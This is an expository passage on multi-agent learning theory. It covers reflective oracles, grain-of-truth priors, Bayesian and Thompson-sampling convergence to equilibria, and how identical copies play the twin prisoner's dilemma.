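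Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the post uses the game of Chicken to suggest that the agents can also reach correlated equilibria that are not Nash equilibria. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Suppose well-funded traders in one agent's market make swerving look bad on even days, and well-funded traders in the other's do so on odd days. Each agent learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight, and the pattern should persist after the traders run out of money, since breaking it leads to a crash. Taken over all days, this alternation is a correlated equilibrium of the single game but is not one of its three Nash equilibria. The post acknowledges that the example is contrived and that the argument for its stability is only a sketch.

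Demski has a different reservation about the result. In his informal picture, an agent's calculation comes later in *logical time* than the calculations it depends on. An agent that forecasts a game by examining smaller versions of it is effectively playing a repeated game, even if it acts only once. It could therefore use tit for tat and cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. But the agents in the convergence argument consider only the payoff of the present decision, and Demski points out that this leads to worse outcomes even for that decision.

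He also thinks that logical induction lets two agents predict each other well, since each can learn from what similar agents have done in similar situations. But a predictor that acts before the other agent finishes its calculation has some risk of error, because only running the whole calculation would remove it.

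## Learning to predict another learner of the same kind, 2016 to 2025

A logical inductor learns about other agents by assigning probabilities to statements about them. A more traditional learner starts with a prior over the strategies the others might use and updates it as they play. Kalai and Lehrer had proved that such players learn to predict each other if their priors contain a grain of truth, but for two decades the only known classes of strategies that met this condition were small. Leike and colleagues note that if tit for tat is added to one of these, the grim-trigger class, the best response may no longer belong to the class.

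In 2016 Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a large class of policies that contains the best responses to priors over the class itself. Wyeth and colleagues reworked the construction in an extended version, dated September 2024, that appeared in 2025. It fills gaps in the proofs and corrects some of the original claims.

### Turning every program into a strategy

A strategy here gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of the player's own actions and observations. The class contains every strategy a program can carry out with random bits and a reflective oracle. This includes every strategy an ordinary program can carry out, whichever oracle the players use. If the oracle is limit-computable, every strategy in the class is too.

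To put a prior on the class, a player needs a list of its members. Listing all programs is easy, but no program can list exactly those that always choose an action. A program that sometimes runs forever does not define a strategy, because its action probabilities add up to less than 1.

Wyeth and colleagues' oracle solves this problem by *completion*. It treats a program that may run forever as one that always halts, outputting 1 with some fixed probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so they define a strategy. Completion changes nothing for programs that always halt, so completing every program in a list of all programs gives a list of all the strategies in the class.

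A program with the oracle can also output 1 with the completed probability q. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and narrows down q by binary search until it knows which side of q the number is on. It outputs 1 if the number is below q, and 0 otherwise. This procedure stops with probability 1, and it avoids an infinite regress because it never runs the program it asks about.

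When a program can fail to halt, the probability assigned to each output is only fixed to within a range. The 2016 oracle could answer at random for any threshold in that range, so repeated binary searches could end at different points, and Leike and colleagues took the average. Their oracle also handled only two outputs. With three or more, completing each output's probability separately might not give probabilities that sum to 1. Wyeth and colleagues defined an oracle that requires the sum to be 1 and proved that such an oracle exists.

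### One forecast for the whole class

The next step is to combine all the strategies into one forecast. Each strategy π gets a positive weight w(π), commonly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of a program for π. Let π(h) be the probability that π takes the actions in a history h, given the observations along the way. The weighted sum Σ w(π)π(h) serves as a Bayesian forecast.

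Weights of this kind add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. This makes it hard to forecast the next action, because the forecast is the sum for the longer history divided by the sum for the shorter one. As the approximations of both sums improve, the ratio may rise or fall, so a program never has a guaranteed lower bound to act on.

Wyeth and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a program Q that has access to its own text. Let ζ be the completion of Q. After a history h, Q outputs the action a with probability

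Σ w(π)π(ha) / ζ(h),

where ha is the history h followed by a. Q finds ζ(h) by asking the oracle about Q itself. The oracle allows any degree of precision, so dividing by ζ(h) causes no trouble. The definition is not circular either, because ζ(h) only concerns actions that come before a.

Completion never lowers a probability, so ζ gives a at least the probability that Q does. Multiplying both by ζ(h), we get

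ζ(ha) ≥ Σ w(π)π(ha) ≥ w(π)π(ha) for every π in the class.

The forecast ζ therefore assigns any sequence of actions at least w(π) times the probability that π assigns it. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem relies on the same property. ζ also belongs to the class, since it is the completion of a program.

### Why the best response belongs to the class

Suppose a player knows the game but not the opponent's strategy, and uses ζ to forecast the opponent's actions. It wants to maximize its total discounted reward, where each round's reward lies between 0 and 1. If each round's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's, rewards after the next 44 rounds make up less than 1% of the maximum total. The player can therefore estimate the value of each action, V(0) and V(1), as precisely as it likes by planning a large enough finite number of rounds ahead.

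To choose an action, the player has the oracle compare V(0) and V(1), as the agents in one-shot games did. It can't always rely on its own estimates, because if the two values are exactly equal, it could refine its estimates forever without finding out. The oracle may answer at random when the values are tied, but both actions are then equally good.

This procedure uses only a program and the oracle, so the best response to ζ is in the class, and ζ already gives it positive weight. Two copies that play this way therefore have a grain of truth about each other. The class includes everything that a program with this oracle can do, which avoids the usual difficulty that each enlargement of the prior creates a new best response outside it.

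Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that in every computable game, players who know each other's programs, and so have nothing to learn, have strategies that are best responses to one another. Each player's program obtains the text of every program, including its own, and uses the oracle to compute its best response. The strategies remain best responses even after histories that never occur in play, which Nash equilibrium does not require.

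### Bayesian players in a known game

The first convergence theorem covers a repeated game in which each round's payoffs depend only on that round's actions. The players see all the actions, and each knows its own payoffs. Each player uses ζ to forecast each opponent separately and plays a best response. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of an *ε-Nash equilibrium* of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

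Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that this follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the earlier paper did not prove it or explicitly construct the class of strategies the theorem needs. They also correct the claim that every player has to know that the others are Bayesian. All the players in the theorem are Bayesian, but they don't have to know this about each other, because ζ gives weight to every strategy in the class.

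In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. A Bayesian player never needs to randomize, because a deterministic best response always exists, but that response is typically outside the class, where the oracle's random answers break ties.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the players will take to learn. But the error bound for Bayesian forecasts still applies, and it depends only on the logarithm of the weight, so it is far lower than a tiny weight might suggest. If the opponent's strategy takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With two actions, the expected total squared error is then at most half the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 347. A player can therefore expect at most about 34,700 rounds in which its forecast misses by 0.1 or more.

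### When the players do not know the game

The players may also not know the rules, or even that the others exist. Each player's prior then covers environments, which are programs that determine the next observation and reward from the history and the player's latest action. Other players are part of the environment. The same oracle completes these programs, and a player's prior can again give positive weight to its true environment.

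But a Bayesian player may never learn to play well here. Suppose two players repeat Matching Pennies, which the first player wins when the pennies match. The first keeps showing heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds out of three, and either player could win every round by changing its strategy. Leike and colleagues show that under some priors neither ever does. These *dogmatic* priors give very high probability to environments in which any departure from the player's present strategy brings zero reward forever. Each player gets some reward from its present strategy, so it never deviates and never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. It learns to predict its rewards accurately, but only for the strategy it is already following.

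Players in a known game cannot have this fear, because they know the payoffs. In an unknown game, they need some reason to explore. *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, provides one. The player draws a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were certainly true. The player then updates the weights and draws again.

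Dogmatic hypotheses predict disaster if a player departs from its usual strategy. If they have 99% of the weight, a Bayesian player, which averages over all its hypotheses, keeps to that strategy. A Thompson sampler draws some other hypothesis about once in every 100 draws and may then depart from the strategy. If no disaster follows, it can rule out the hypotheses that predicted one.

The player has to follow each hypothesis long enough for a plan to produce its reward. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) have the player keep a hypothesis until later rewards make up only a small fraction of the remaining discounted total, and they let this fraction shrink towards zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, the player would draw a new hypothesis after 44 rounds. Leike and colleagues prove that for any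 countable class of environments that contains the true one, the expected difference between the player's future reward and the best possible one approaches zero.

A program with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling, so an environment that contains other Thompson samplers is in the class. The single-player theorem therefore applies to each sampler. This gives the second convergence theorem, that in any computable game the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1.

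Leike's thesis gives Matching Pennies as an example. Each player could win half the time by tossing a fair coin, so each eventually expects to win nearly half the time or more. Their chances of winning add up to 1, so neither can expect to win much more than half. If one player clearly favoured one side, the other could exploit the bias, so both must randomize almost evenly most of the time.

Wyeth and colleagues found that this theorem requires the prior's weights to add up to 1 from the start, a stricter assumption than the 2016 version stated. If the weights add up to only 0.8, one draw in five produces no hypothesis, and the player's behaviour is undefined. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might not add up to 1.

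| | Bayesian players | Thompson samplers |
|---|---|---|
| What players must know | The game and their own payoffs | Neither the rules nor that others exist |
| Games covered | Repeated games with visible actions | Any computable game |
| Weights in the prior | May add up to less than 1 | Must add up to 1 |
| What converges | Play gets within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium and stays there, with probability 1 | The probability that a player is within ε of a best response approaches 1 |

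The guarantee for Thompson samplers has drawbacks. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues construct a case in which the player never stops making experiments that lower its reward, although it makes them less and less often. In another example, one lever always gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n other levers gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An impatient Bayesian player keeps pulling the first lever, while a Thompson sampler tries n/2 of the others on average before it finds the best one. If an environment contains a trap, the player may walk into it, and its behaviour then counts as optimal because every action is equally bad. Players also don't generally learn how others would respond to actions that they themselves no longer try.

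### How the older impossibility theorems fail to apply

The new class satisfies all but one of the four conditions that Nachbar proved incompatible. The exception is purity, which requires every randomizing strategy to have a deterministic version in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues show this with another contrary program. In round t, it queries the oracle on whether the t-th program on the list of all programs outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list. If a strategy is at position 50, the contrary program is certain to do the opposite of it in round 50. So no deterministic strategy in the class can always choose actions that the contrary program might take.

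Foster and Young's theorem assumes that the players' payoffs include a random amount drawn from a continuous range, which makes exact ties impossible. The new construction drops this assumption because its rewards come from programs. There are only countably many programs, so a random draw from a continuous range would almost surely give a reward that none of them produces.

Wyeth and colleagues add that the exact ties can occur here because ζ includes programs that sometimes run forever. The oracle has some freedom in completing these programs, enough to influence ζ so that two actions are equally valuable. I find this the less comfortable part of the solution. Foster and Young's proof works because a player's forecasts do not depend on the player's private payoffs. But a reflective oracle has to give consistent answers about all programs at once, including those that contain the payoffs,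 so the players rely on a common source that has in effect already taken their payoffs into account.

Thompson samplers also do not exactly maximize their expected reward. They choose a hypothesis at random, which can make their actions random even when no two actions are exactly tied.

### Two copies that learn about each other

Both theorems apply to two copies as long as the copies use separate random bits. In these models the players act simultaneously, and their actions within a round are independent given their histories. If one player cooperates with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.5, both cooperate with probability 0.3. Actions in different rounds can still be correlated, because players respond to what they have seen.

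A player's current action is therefore no evidence about what its copy is doing in the same round. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the environment a player faces does not depend on the player's own strategy. In the formula for the probability of an observation given the history and the latest action, the player's own action probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel out. Leike's thesis had described the environment as dependent on the player's strategy, since the other players react to its actions.

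Suppose that a Bayesian player in the twin prisoner's dilemma cares only about the current round and has become almost certain that its opponent runs the same program. The oracle correctly reports the probability p that the copy will cooperate, which is also the player's own probability of cooperating. But the player holds p fixed when it compares its options, as a causal decision theorist would, so it defects whatever p is. The only accurate prediction is therefore p = 0. Learning that its opponent is a copy lets the player predict this correctly, but both copies still defect and earn 1 in every round.

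Patient copies may cooperate, because today's action affects what the copy does later. As a simplified case, suppose the player gives probability c to an opponent that follows the grim-trigger strategy and never defects first, and probability 1 − c to one that always defects. Rewards one round later count for δ times as much. Compared with defecting from the start, cooperating in the first round and then continuing only if the opponent also cooperated gains

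(4δ − 2)/(1 − δ)

against grim trigger, and loses 1 against constant defection. With δ = 0.9 the gain is 16, so cooperation is better if c is above 1/17, or about 6%. Two copies with such a prior cooperate forever. If c is lower, both defect in the first round and go on defecting. Each pair ends up with accurate predictions, and the convergence theorems do not favour either outcome. When the copies do cooperate, they do so for the same reason that two patient strangers might.

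While the copies are still learning, their forecasts can violate the identity constraint. Suppose a player is certain to cooperate but thinks its copy has only a 50% chance of cooperating. It then assigns a 50% chance to a mismatch, although two copies with the same history and no ties to break cannot act differently. The error shrinks toward zero as the player becomes more certain that its copy will cooperate. But the Bayesian player's prior contains no hypothesis under which the copy's action depends on the player's action in the same round, so its model can never represent this link directly.

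Separate random bits help in the differing game. If two unlabelled copies toss coins, they take two rounds on average to produce different outputs. From then on, one copy's history shows that it output 1 while the other output 0, and the other's history shows the reverse. The copies can use this difference to keep their roles and win every later round. This is an equilibrium, though the theorems don't guarantee that the copies will find it. If the copies shared all their random bits, their histories would always be identical.

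Shared random bits could also mislead two Thompson samplers. Their priors cover environments in which the reward depends on the current action in any computable way. One hypothesis is that cooperating always gives a reward of 3 and defecting always gives 1, as if the copy mirrored the player's choice. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues assume that each hypothesis is drawn independently of everything else. Two copies that draw independently will sometimes act differently, and a single mismatch refutes the mirror hypothesis. With identical random bits and oracle answers, they would always act alike and never see a counterexample. They might well settle on cooperation, but the convergence theorem does not cover them because their actions are no longer independent.

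The copies also need the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for subagents within a single mind. It is more plausible for two copies of one program than for most players, but only if both copies approximate the oracle by the same method and for the same length of time.
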